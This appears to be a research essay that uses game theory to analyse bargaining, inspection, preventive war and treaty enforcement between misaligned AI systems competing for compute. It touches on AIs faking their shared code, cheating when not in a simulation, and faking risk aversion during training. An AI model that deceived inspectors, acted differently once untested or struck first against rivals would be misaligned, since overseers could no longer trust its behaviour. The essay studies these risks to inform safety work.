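Two AIs that had exchanged information in this way could replace the war with a lottery. In Clifton's version, B reveals its strength and its secret technology to A, which has promised not to exploit them, and the two then hold a lottery that gives B the same chance of winning as the war would. A simulated war, like the one the LessWrong optimist proposed in 2017, would estimate the odds and draw a winner in one step. Either way, a strong B could expect 70 units and A could expect 30, which is 10 more for each than they could expect from a real war.

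The simulation need not be exact. A strong B prefers the simulation to fighting as long as it gives B at least a 60% chance of winning, and A prefers it as long as it gives A at least 20%. It can therefore misjudge the odds by up to 10 percentage points in either direction and both sides will still prefer it. The margin is wider if both would lose more by fighting.

To simulate a war instead of fighting it, the parties would have to enter their real weapons and plans, but each would gain by entering imaginary ones. They would still need proof of what each side has, which the simulation could then use. The loser would also have to make a binding promise not to start a real war afterwards.

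### Fakes, hidden copies and unreadable minds

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge a practical obstacle, which is that a party must show that the code it has shared is the code that governs its behaviour. B could hand over a copy altered to remember weapons B does not have, or a faithful copy while a stronger version waited offline on other machines. If A could read the memory of the machines B was negotiating from, it might detect the altered copy but not the offline version. A third party that ran B's hardware could vouch for the copy, but misaligned AIs may have no third party they both trust. Any copy can also report only what it believes about B's chips, power supplies and weapons, and B may have planted those beliefs.

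Inspection can prevent war even if it is sometimes fooled. Suppose a strong B always passes, and a weak B manages to pass with probability f. If A made its demand after the inspection, it would choose the safe 40 units whenever the chance that a B that had passed was weak was no more than one third. This works out as

f ≤ (1 − q) / 2q.

| A's initial belief that B is weak | Highest rate of successful fakes at which A stops gambling |
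|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 17% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

If A initially thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, an inspection that a weak B could fool 40% of the time would still prevent war. But an AI that is far stronger than its rival expects needs nearly perfect proof of its strength, and the risk of war is greatest in that case.

It may also be hard to tell what an AI has committed to. An ordinary program can state a commitment explicitly, but DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a neural network's commitment may be implicit in a complex set of parameters. They doubt that separately trained AIs could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated. Competing developers would have to plan for this before their AIs came into conflict. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that a neural network could run a version of their program,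 with learned strategies in place of the fixed parts, but they leave the details open.

The program is given no information about how many layers deep in a simulation it is running, because a program with that information could cooperate in simulations and cheat in reality. This safeguard would be difficult to reproduce in a neural network, since an advanced AI might find other clues that it was in a test.

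### When more information leads to war

If A knew B's strength exactly, it would never need to gamble, but partial information can lead it to gamble. Suppose A thinks there is only a one in four chance that B is weak, so it makes the safe demand and there is no war. A then learns to detect a trait that every weak B and one in three strong Bs have. Half of all Bs have the trait, and half of those are weak. When A detects the trait, it sees an even chance that B is weak and demands 80 units. In a quarter of all cases, B has the trait but is strong, and they fight.

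A still wants the information, because its average result rises from 40 units to 45. This fits Clifton's warning that small improvements in disclosure could worsen conflict even if perfect disclosure would end it. The type of error also matters. War came in this case because strong Bs looked weak. If the detector's only mistake had been to take some weak Bs for strong, A would have kept making the safe demand to every B it thought was strong, and no strong B would have had to fight.

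Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, examine a different kind of knowledge, which is how well each party knows what winning would be worth to it. In their model, two rivals escalate until one concedes or a disaster strikes at a random time. A disaster leaves both with nothing. If one concedes first, it gets 1 and the other gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it. If the rivals start out alike and both learn more about their own stakes, disaster becomes less likely, because a party that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner, and one concession ends the confrontation. When the value of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the probability of avoiding disaster rises from 0.286 if neither knows its own value to 0.533 if both do.

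When two parties have unequal knowledge, a small improvement in what one of them knows can make peace less likely. In an example from Sorokin and Winter, winning is worth between 0 and 1. One party knows its value exactly, while the other has only vague information and so always estimates a value close to 0.5. The vaguely informed party concedes almost at once against most opponents, and the probability of peace is above 0.9999. If both knew their values exactly, it would be 0.873. The model has no offers, no way to divide the prize and, as Sorokin and Winter stress, no disclosure to an opponent. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that AIs that understand their own interests better will always be more peaceful, but it does not count against inspection.

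### Evidence that would settle the question

The dispute between optimists and pessimists depends largely on whether inspection will improve faster than faking. Researchers could test this by training AIs separately, giving each a hidden strength and a reward for bluffing, and letting them inspect one another before they bargain. They would record how often a weak AI passes for strong and how often a strong one fails to prove its strength. The optimists' view would gain support if both rates fell as the AIs became more capable. The test would have to include AIs built by different developers, since copies of one model should be able to read each other more easily.

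A second experiment could test whether an AI can prove its strength without exposing its weak points. Clifton notes that the unraveling argument works again if a party can do this, in which case the AIs would not need conditional disclosure.

Even good inspection would not help much if most of an AI's strength lay in secrets that a rival could neutralise within hours of seeing them. Security researchers could estimate how much strength depends on secrecy by testing how much less often an attacking AI succeeds once the defender has learned its methods. They could use the same trials to measure the gap between the best and worst odds in a fight. If that gap were smaller than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, a fixed division of resources could prevent a fight without any inspection.

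## Keeping agreements while power shifts

Two AIs that know each other's strength exactly can still fight if their relative strength is about to change. Suppose B will soon be much stronger than A. B can promise to keep sharing fairly, but once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more. A can foresee this and may do better to fight now, while its chances are good. Political scientists call this preventive war. It is a commitment problem because B cannot bind itself to the deal that would keep the peace.

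### Why the weakening side attacks

Suppose A and B dispute a resource that yields 100 units in each of two periods. If they fight, each side loses 10 units once, and the winner takes the whole yield from then on. A would win with probability 0.7 now but only 0.1 in the second period. If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 units, and B expects 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50.

To keep the peace, B would have to offer A at least 130 in total. B can give up the whole 100 in the first period. But in the second, B could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war, so it will leave A no more than 20. Peace is worth at most 120 to A, so A attacks. Both would do better if something could hold B to giving A 70 and keeping 30 in each period. A would then get 140 and B would get 60, which is 10 more than each expects from the war.

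A smaller shift need not lead to war. If A's later chance is 0.3, B expects only 60 from a later war and will leave A up to 40. Peace can then give A 140, more than 130. Whether A gets that much depends on who gains the 20 units the parties save by not fighting in the second period.

| Who gains the later saving | A's later share if its chance is 0.1 | A's later share if its chance is 0.3 | Lowest later chance at which A keeps the peace |
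|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Both equally | 10 | 30 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0.4 |

Fearon assumes that the rising party sets the terms, as in the last row. He adds that the declining party could help itself with a binding vow to fight later if the terms are too harsh. This works when A's later chance of winning is 0.3. If A vows to fight for anything less than 30, B does better to concede 30 and keep 70 than to fight for an expected 60. When A's chance is 0.1, B would fight rather than concede 30, because it expects 80 from fighting.

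According to Powell, war breaks out when the amount that the rising party can secure by fighting grows by more than peace would save. In the example, B can secure 50 by fighting now and 80 by fighting later, a rise of 30, while peace saves only 20. If A's later chance of winning were 0.3, the rise would be only 10, and the condition for war would not be met.

As Fearon points out, A attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once B is stronger, not because it expects B to attack later. Neither side misjudges the other's aims. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy, whatever Russia had promised. Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doubts that Germany's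 fear caused the war by itself, but it made Berlin more willing to risk one.

A smaller shift in power can start a war when the parties have a longer future at stake. With eleven periods instead of two, and the same one-off costs, A attacks unless it expects its chance of winning later to be at least 0.65, even on the best terms B could credibly offer. Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction of the yield, so a larger shift is needed to start one. If war destroys a fifth of the yield and the parties care about the future almost as much as the present, A's chance has to fall by more than 25 percentage points (0.2 / 0.8). AIs that could rebuild their chips and power stations in a few years, and then use them for centuries, would be closer to the case with one-off costs, so patience would make them more likely to fight over a small shift.

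### The advantage of striking first

Clifton calls an attack on a rising rival pre-emptive. Fearon reserves that word for a different problem, in which each side has better odds attacking first than waiting to be attacked. He gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

In the earlier example of a single dispute over 100 units, each side loses 10 by fighting, and A wins with probability 0.6 if both attack at once. Each side will keep a deal only if its share is at least what it expects to get from a surprise attack.

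| A's chance if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Lowest share A accepts | Highest share B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 55 | 65 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 65 | 55 |

In the last row, a 60–40 split is still better for both than an open war, which would give A 50 and B 30. But A could get 65 by launching a surprise attack, and B could get 45 by launching one, so neither can trust the other to keep to the split. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of the first strike may not survive to retaliate.

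This problem arises only when attacking improves a side's odds of winning. If attacking just takes fewer resources than defending, the bargaining range narrows, but the parties can still keep a bargain inside it. Fearon also doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars on its own, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons until July 1914. He thinks this advantage more often makes other causes worse by leaving less room for a deal.

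Powell treats the first strike as another kind of power shift. If A negotiates instead of attacking, it gives B the chance to strike first, and A's odds of winning drop at once. Between AIs, the drop could be steep if one successful intrusion could shut down a rival's data centres before the rival responded. An AI could reduce the danger by keeping copies of itself and some weapons where its rival cannot reach them. If defenders have better odds than attackers, the range of deals both sides prefer to war is wider than the 20 units they would lose by fighting.

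These examples also assume that A and B are alone. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, considers an agent that has located one other agent and can never rule out more. It wants to survive as long as possible, and it can strike the other agent, collaborate with it, or do neither. In one example, the other agent is certain to keep attacking. If nobody else intervenes, the agent can expect to survive 2.63 time steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does neither. But an unseen agent might punish it for striking, or might remove the attacker without its help and then reward it for holding back. Dam proves that striking remains the best choice, whatever else the agent believes, if it thinks the probability that an unseen agent will act is at most 0.445. Above that threshold, some beliefs make another choice better. When the agent looks two hundred steps ahead, the threshold falls to 0.039.

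This does not prove that striking first is a mistake. The beliefs that reverse the answer may be far-fetched, and an AI with good evidence about who else exists could rule them out. The result also does not apply to an agent that knows every other choice would destroy it. In addition, the agents in the model have nothing to divide. But the result still counts against arguments for striking first that consider only two AIs, such as the forum post in which an AI gains one percentage point by attacking a rival that waits.

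### Compute as a source of further power

So far B has grown stronger for reasons unrelated to the bargain. But dividing compute can itself shift power, because whoever gets more chips can use them to find flaws in the other's software, design weapons or train a more capable successor. A concession today therefore weakens A in the next negotiation. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands. The Finns refused, partly because they believed Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

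Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that a state may concede territory even when doing so weakens it in later bargaining. In his model, one state proposes a division of territory in each period, and the other accepts it or fights. The territory each held in the previous period determines its chance of winning. If that chance changes smoothly with territory, war never happens. A small concession slightly reduces the weaker side's future strength, but it lets that side enjoy what it has left for another period. The stronger side can always find a demand small enough that the other would rather concede than fight, and it does better making that demand than starting a war.

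Peace of this kind may still ruin the weaker side. If we ignore the cost of war, a division of compute is stable when each party's share equals its chance of winning with that share. If an AI with 60% of the compute would win only 55% of the time, its share exceeds its chance of winning, and it will have to give some back until the two match. But if 60% of the compute gives it an 80% chance of winning, it can demand more, and each gain makes it stronger. The weaker AI then gradually loses its compute until it has little or nothing left, although at every step it does better to concede than to fight.

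War becomes possible when a small transfer causes a jump in the odds of winning, as when a state gains the far side of a mountain range. For AIs the equivalent might be the last few chips needed to train a system that can break a rival's encryption. In Fearon's model even a small jump can lead to war if the parties are patient enough. Powell attributes this to the model treating the loss from war as one-off, which makes it negligible over a long future. If war instead permanently destroys a tenth of the resource, the jump has to be about 11 percentage points, rising to 25 if war destroys a fifth.

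Even smooth shifts in power may lead to war. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, argues that Fearon's peaceful result requires both sides to value the future equally, and that adding a third party can also undo it. There might well be more than two misaligned AIs, and they might well value the future differently. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next year has little reason to care about its compute in ten years, while a rival outside human control might care a great deal.

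Fearon's result somewhat weakens one of Goldstein's arguments. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise in a dispute over whether AIs may improve themselves, because allowing limited improvement would also allow a limited shift in power. But Fearon's model can accommodate a limited shift if it is gradual. A small improvement that unexpectedly produces a large new ability would be harder to accommodate.

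### Limits on growth

The rising party can sometimes avoid a war by staying weaker than it could be. In the two-period example, B expects 50 units if A attacks. If B limits its own growth so that A's later chance of winning is 0.3 instead of 0.1, B can avoid the war by giving A all of the first 100 units and slightly more than 30 of the second 100. That leaves B with almost 70, nearly 20 more than it expects from war.

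Chadefaux proves that in a two-period model of this type, war never occurs if the parties can bargain over the sources of their power as well as the prize, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. States sometimes bargain this way, and have limited their missiles by treaty and created demilitarised zones. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border to show that France did not intend to attack, but war still followed.

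In Chadefaux's basic model, the things that make a party powerful have no other use, so a state that gives up a cannon loses only power. Chips are both a source of power and part of what the AIs want, so an AI that gives them up to reassure its rival also loses some of the resources they are competing for. It could instead keep the chips and accept restrictions on their use, but the rival would find it harder to monitor how the chips are used than to count them.

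If B's growth comes from better algorithms, B could keep the odds level by giving A a copy of each discovery, though it cannot give up the discovery itself as it could a warship. Sharing would also make both more productive, but A would still have to make sure that B had shared everything important. Rivals outside the agreement are another obstacle, since two AIs that slow their growth together may fall behind a third that does not.

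### Programs that read each other

Limits on growth remove the temptation to break a promise. The alternative is to make the promise binding. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how computer programs could do this in a single encounter. Each player submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. For example, a program could cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise.

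In the forum post's example, two AIs get 50 each if both wait and 20 each if both attack, while an AI that attacks a waiting rival gets 51. Suppose each AI submits a program that waits if the other's program is identical and attacks otherwise. Both then wait and get 50. An AI that submits a different program is attacked and gets at most 20, so it gains nothing by switching. Tennenholtz proves that similar programs can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

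Like DiGiovanni and Clifton's matching devices, this program would punish a rival whose code had one extra line. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria very brittle and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing their code. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) had proposed one that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise does whatever its opponent does against it. This resembles tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

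Players can bind themselves with contracts and agents as well as programs, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, uses a more general model that covers all three. In one example, a divorcing couple is choosing lawyers. Tough lawyers always fight, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and fight everyone else. If each spouse can see what kind of lawyer the other has hired, it is best to hire a flexible one whatever the other does, and the couple settles.

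Rules that depend on each other can also conflict. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other device instead of to that device's final action, and by requiring every possible pair of devices to produce a definite result. Their theorem, on which Clifton relies, shows that one specially constructed set of devices makes the efficient outcomes possible in equilibrium for a game between two players who have no private information. The theorem does not hold for every set of devices.

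For preventive war, the most important assumption is that the device stays in control. In the two-period example, B could adopt a program that gives A 70 units in each period if A has adopted the matching program, and fights otherwise. A could read the program and see that it would keep the peace, but could not tell whether B would still be running it in the second period, when B is stronger and would gain by replacing it. In both theorems, B cannot replace the program because the players choose a device once and cannot change it later.

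The same gap remains in experiments. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents in games where each agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals, and then decides whether to commit. The agents must carry out their proposals if all of them commit, and otherwise they choose freely. Self-interested agents learned to use these commitments, and with the researchers' training method they often did better than agents trained separately, agents that could pay one another to cooperate, and agents guided by a mediator.

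This is encouraging evidence that agents can learn which promises are worth making. But the environment enforces every promise, so the agents never have to create a way to bind themselves or judge whether it will hold. In the basic game, a commitment also covers only the current step, so an agent cannot make the promise that would avert a preventive war, which is to be generous after it becomes stronger.

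### Who would enforce a treaty?

States face the same difficulty when one of them may gain a decisive lead through AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival. Much of the analysis also applies to a rising AI and a declining one.

Patell and Guest find that sacrificing something to show good faith would not work. A state that secretly means to exploit its lead gains even more from avoiding a preventive war than an honest state does, so it would make the same sacrifice. A deposit that the rising party loses if it breaks its promise is more likely to work. In the two-period example, B has to leave A at least 30 units in the second period. Once B is strong, it could offer A nothing, because A would expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from a war. B would therefore gain 30 units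 by breaking its promise, so it will keep the promise only if its deposit is worth more than that.

Whoever holds the deposit must also be able to keep it from B once B is stronger. If A holds it, B may be able to take it by force. If a third AI holds it, that AI must be strong enough to resist B and must not want the deposit for itself. The deposit must also still be valuable to B later. Patell and Guest note that a sum of money that looks enormous today might seem trivial after AI has transformed the economy.

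The prospects for peace are better when nobody is sure that the shift will happen. Say A thinks its chance of winning will fall to 0.1 with probability r and will otherwise stay at 0.7. Even if B sets the later terms, A will get 60 in the second period if nothing has changed and 0 if B has grown. Peace is then worth up to 100 + 60(1 − r) to A, so A will accept it as long as r is below one half. B may therefore need to reassure A only a little. But transparency could also be dangerous, because an inspection that convinced A that B was certain to grow could start a war that A's doubt had prevented.

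Patell and Guest also worry that a state's intentions may change once it has overwhelming power, because new people take office or the old ones change their minds. An AI's intentions would be more predictable than a government's if it kept the same goals as it grew, but less predictable if developers kept retraining it or if it could not control what its successors wanted.

The most secure promise is one that the rising party cannot break. B might build its future systems so that they are unable to attack A, or would refuse to. Patell and Guest identify several obstacles. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A would have to check every powerful system B disclosed and make sure B had no others. Because AI systems help build their successors, each generation would also have to refuse to build a next one without the same restriction. Misaligned AIs might be better than today's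 developers at controlling their successors, but a rival would still need proof that they had done so.

Chips that restrict what they can run might enforce such limits without relying on the AI's own goals. Patell and Guest discuss one family of designs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which could still take several years to develop. These chips would have to make up nearly all of the computing power that mattered, since a hidden data centre full of ordinary chips would escape the limits. They would also have to resist tampering by an owner who holds them for years while growing more capable. And B could obey every restriction while using the chips for ordinary research, which might produce a weapon that needs no AI to operate.

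Any of these solutions also has to be ready before power shifts. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chips for the AI that enforces the treaty take nearly a year to make. A merger would need no enforcer, but if the joint successor also took a year to build and check, and power would shift within six months, A would still have reason to attack now.

Enforcement also has to use few enough resources to make peace worthwhile, since constantly guarding a peace can consume more than a war would. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. For AIs, inspectors, restricted chips and idle reserves would all add to the resources needed to keep the peace.

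### Measuring the shift and testing the promise

Researchers could measure some of these quantities by having AI agents attack and defend computer networks while varying the share of compute each side gets. If the side with 60% of the compute won about 55% of the contests, Fearon's model would predict a stable balance. If it won 80%, the weaker side would face gradual elimination. A sudden jump in the win rate at some division of compute would show where a small concession might lead to war. Researchers could also let one side move first in some contests to measure the advantage of surprise, then compare it with the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

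To test whether agents keep their promises as they gain power, researchers could let two agents agree on a division, then have one inspect the other and predict what it would do after an upgrade. They would then upgrade the inspected agent, or let it train its own successor, and give the stronger system a chance to gain by breaking the agreement. Clifton's doubts about early AIs would be much less warranted if upgraded agents kept promises they could gain by breaking, and their partners could reliably tell in advance which ones would. If agents kept their promises but their partners could not predict it, the danger of preventive war would remain, because an agent has to decide whether to attack before its partner has grown stronger and had the chance to prove itself.

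Restricted chips need a harsher test, in which skilled attackers, helped by the most capable AI available, keep the chips for months while a separate team tries to detect tampering remotely. Chips that passed would help only if developers could install them before power shifted, so the time needed to replace existing hardware matters as much as how well the chips resist tampering.

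## Whether compute, energy and matter can be divided

Two AIs, A and B, can agree to give A 60 units of a resource and B 40 only if the resource can be divided into those amounts. Compute, energy and matter can all be divided like this, though in different ways.

Two AIs could divide compute by splitting the many thousands of chips in a large data centre, taking different data centres, or using the same chips at different hours, as cloud computing customers already do. They could share a power station's output, with meters to record how much goes to each. Taking turns with energy is less convenient, because electricity that nobody uses or stores is lost. They could divide matter by weight or by territory, for example by drawing a line across an ore field or taking different asteroids. Taking turns does not work for ore or fuel, because whatever one AI consumes is no longer there for the other.

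AIs can reach a peaceful split even if resources can only be divided into fairly large blocks. In the 100-unit example, both sides do better than war if A gets more than 50 but less than 70 units, so ten blocks of 10 units are enough. Four blocks of 25 are too large, because the closest splits give A either 50, which is no better for it than war, or 75, which leaves B with less than the 30 it expects from war. The blocks have to be smaller when war would destroy less, because the range of splits that both sides prefer to war is narrower.

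### What resists division

Some assets lose value when the parties split them. Suppose that dividing a cluster of chips wastes 15 of the 100 units, because neither part can run the largest jobs. A still needs 50 units and B still needs 30, so the parties have 5 units to bargain over instead of 20. If splitting wasted more than the 20 units that fighting wastes, no split would leave both better off than war. Divisibility is therefore a matter of degree. Wood, who models civil war settlements, similarly finds that the more indivisible the parties think the stakes are, the fewer divisions they can settle on, and the less it takes to shake their confidence that the other side will keep compromising.

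A training run can need most of the chips at once, usually because it has to meet a deadline, such as finishing before a rival. Without a deadline, an AI with half the chips could often train the same system in about twice the time.

Half a chip factory may make no chips, because every chip passes through the same line of machines. But A and B can divide the output, with A taking 60 of every 100 chips, for example. Control of the factory is harder to divide. Whoever runs it could cut off the other's supply or put hidden flaws in the other's chips. Similarly, whoever operates a single large power source could switch the other party off.

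Control over who may use force is the hardest to divide, because neither A nor B can trust the other with all of it. If they take turns, whoever goes first can refuse to hand over control. If B sells its claim to A, A can use force to take the payment back. They could each keep their own forces, or build weapons that fire only if both consent, but then neither would have the sole control they were disputing.

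### Payments, linked disputes and lotteries

Fearon is sceptical of indivisibility partly because states have long used side payments. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. If A takes a chip factory that is worth 100 units to either party, it can pay B between 30 and 50 units in energy or other goods, and both do better than they would by fighting. A should pay in instalments, because B could otherwise take the whole sum and then fight for the factory.

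Linking two disputes has the same effect. If a factory is worth 60 units and a power station 40, A can take the factory and B the power station, even though neither would work if cut in two.

Land became harder to trade once nationalism made leaders answer to their publics for it. Fearon illustrates this by contrasting the Congress of Vienna with the negotiations after the First World War. Powell discusses other scholars who put more weight on indivisibility. Hassner argues that people often see sacred places as impossible to share, and that territory comes to look indivisible the longer a dispute over it lasts. Goddard argues that indivisibility depends on how the parties justify their claims while they bargain. An AI that wants paperclips has no reason to prefer one data centre to another just like it, but an AI whose goal concerned a particular place or machine might be less willing to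 accept a substitute.

Powell's more basic objection is that even if A and B dispute something that only one of them can have, they can still draw lots for it. War already works like a lottery, except that it also destroys part of the prize. If they hold a draw with the same odds as the war, A can expect 60 units and B 40, compared with 50 and 30 from fighting. Any draw that gives A a chance between 50% and 70% is better for both than war, which is the same range as for a division. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same as in court.

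As in the earlier example of a ten-sided die, though, the loser can still attack. Honouring a lost draw would leave the loser with nothing, while fighting gives A an expected 50 units and B an expected 30, so whichever side loses has a reason to fight. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A and B would need some way to make the loser honour the result, such as a deposit or a joint successor.

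Without any such device, the parties can still make limited use of a draw if the winner compensates the loser. The loser has no reason to fight if it gets what a war would give it, which is 50 units for A and 30 for B. If A wins the draw and pays B 30, A keeps 70. If B wins and pays A 50, B keeps 50. A therefore gets either 70 or 50, so a draw that nobody enforces can decide only who gets the 20 units that the parties save by not fighting.

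Clifton agrees with Powell about the loser of a draw, using the example of two countries that dispute a holy site, but lists parties that have no means of drawing lots as a separate case. AIs should seldom have that problem. Each could pick a secret number, send the other an encrypted copy, and then reveal the number. The sum of the two numbers would decide the winner. The AI that learns the result first might refuse to reveal its number if it has lost, so they would have to agree that refusing counts as losing, and the loser would have to honour that agreement too.

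### When a double share is worth more than twice as much

Even when a resource is perfectly divisible, a preference for gambling can rule out every peaceful division, as it did earlier when only A valued a share by its square. Suppose now that both AIs value shares this way, and that a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units. If the whole stock is worth 1, the winner's 80 units are worth 0.8² = 0.64. A wins with probability 0.6, so war is worth 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384 to A. To accept peace, A needs a guaranteed share of at least √0.384 of the stock, or about 62 units. B needs at least √(0.4 × 0.64) = √0.256, or about 51 units. No division can satisfy both, because together they need about 113 units.

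The result depends on how steeply value rises with an AI's share. In this table, the value of a share to each AI is the share raised to a power. A power of 1 makes value proportional to the share, and a lower power makes each extra unit worth less than the one before.

| Power | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 12.8 | 41.6 |
| 1 | 48.0 | 32.0 | 80.0 |
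| 1.5 | 56.9 | 43.4 | 100.3 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 50.6 | 112.6 |

Once the power reaches just under 1.5, no guaranteed division is better than war for both A and B. A more destructive war would make such a division possible again. At a power of 2, fighting would have to destroy about 29 units or more.

Both sides prefer a lottery to war at every power in the table. If value is the square of the share, a lottery for the whole stock that gives A a 60% chance of winning is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.384 and 0.256. Powell notes that this applies to any party that likes gambling. Such a party may refuse every fixed share, but if the odds are the same, it still prefers a gamble that destroys nothing to one that destroys part of the stock. The loser again has no reason to honour the result, so a taste for risk also leads to a commitment problem.

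### Taking turns

A resource is harder to divide when amounts below some threshold are worthless. Suppose A and B each have a training project that needs at least 60 of 100 chips at the same time. If A gets 60 chips and B gets 40, B can't run its project, and if they split the chips evenly, neither can. But they can take turns, since developers can save a training run and resume it later.

Suppose the chips will last ten months. A war would take two months, during which neither could train, and the winner would then have the cluster for the other eight. A can expect 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 months of training from war, and B can expect 3.2. If they take turns, A can have six months and B four. Any schedule that gives A between 4.8 and 6.8 months is better than war for both. While one of them trains on 60 chips, the other can use the remaining 40 for smaller jobs.

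The threshold also changes which losses from a war matter. If fighting destroyed 20 chips, the winner would still have 80, more than its project needs. In this example, A gains from sharing only because it avoids losing two months of training.

The length of the turns matters too. If A takes its six months in one block, it then has nothing more to gain from the agreement. It would attack, because fighting for the last four months could be expected to give it 0.6 × (4 − 2) = 1.2 months of training. If they alternate instead, with three days for A and then two for B, each always has future turns to lose by attacking. With T months left, A can expect about 0.6 × T from sharing but only 0.6 × (T − 2) from war. A schedule of short turns can therefore be self-enforcing, unlike a single draw for the whole cluster.

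This works only if holding the cluster does not help an AI win a fight. If holding it raised A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9, A could refuse to hand over the chips on its first turn and expect 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 months, more than the six it would get by sharing.

### Do returns to compute diminish?

Whether the value an AI gets from compute rises faster than its share depends partly on how it uses the compute. In training, returns diminish steeply by one measure, because each tenfold increase in compute has cut language models' prediction error by a modest and roughly constant proportion. In running finished systems, returns are closer to proportional, because twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies. In a race or a war, returns can be more than proportional, because a small lead may decide who takes everything. A single AI could face all three patterns at once, with diminishing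 returns from most of its chips and a sharp jump in value at the point where it could overpower its rival.

The other part is how the AI values what it makes. Suppose its paperclip output rises with the square of its share of the chips, but it values paperclips by the square root of their number. The two effects cancel, so the AI values chips in proportion to its share of them.

An AI that values each extra paperclip less than the last could still value a large share of compute disproportionately more than a small one. If it were convinced that only the winner of some later war would keep anything, a share too small to win would be nearly worthless to it, and the extra compute that brought victory within reach would be very valuable. But it would have to be strongly convinced, because even a modest chance of using a small share for its goals without winning a war would give it a reason to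 take that share.

### AIs that dislike risk

Forethought recommends training AIs towards "constant absolute risk aversion", in which an AI values wealth w at

1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means a stronger dislike of risk. The value approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so beyond a certain point extra wealth hardly matters. With α at 0.01 per dollar, an AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe.

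Two AIs like this would have very little reason to fight. Suppose a war would give everything to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, leaving the loser with nothing. A would accept −ln(0.4) / 0.01, or about $92, instead of fighting, and B would accept about $51, however much was at stake and even if the war destroyed nothing. If α were ten thousand times smaller, A would still settle for less than a million dollars.

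The sums grow if each party consists of many copies that care only about their own pay, because each copy must then be paid separately, as Forethought notes. A million such copies would want $92 million in total, which is still little compared with the value of the world's chips. If B were risk-averse and A were not, the two AIs would also have many possible deals, but A could demand nearly everything and B would concede it.

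*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attempt at this kind of training. The researchers wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the statement that money and compute have "steeply diminishing marginal utility for me", and trained four open models to behave as though the description were always in front of them. In the two models from Google's Gemma family, the training carried over strongly to gambles over GPU hours, a measure of computing time. The two Qwen models, from Alibaba, improved less on the main tests, but when the question format changed they did better than models trained directly on gambles. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have taken.

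All four models also came to prefer quicker rewards. An AI like that has less reason to wait its turn on a shared cluster, but also less reason to accept the losses of a war now for more compute later.

It is unclear how much of this would hold for a misaligned AI. Forethought acknowledges that risk aversion learned from small gambles might not extend to a chance of taking over the world, and that an AI that already wanted vast resources might fake caution during training. Developers would also have to choose to train AIs to be risk-averse, and an AI without this training could have any attitude to risk.

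Current models offer some evidence about that default. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had models choose between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and measured the fixed number at which each model switched from the gamble. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, which is risk-averse. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which count as risk-neutral on the paper's scale. An AI that valued tokens by their square would switch at about 14. In a related game with the same average payoff, the highest figure among nine models was 10.44, from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. None of the models liked risk nearly enough to rule out a fixed division.

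Higher stakes made the leading models more cautious. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept a sure payment about 5% below a gamble's average payoff when that average was $10, and about 15% below it when the average was $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues also told models that their tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores they received. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became more cautious, while GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played as before.

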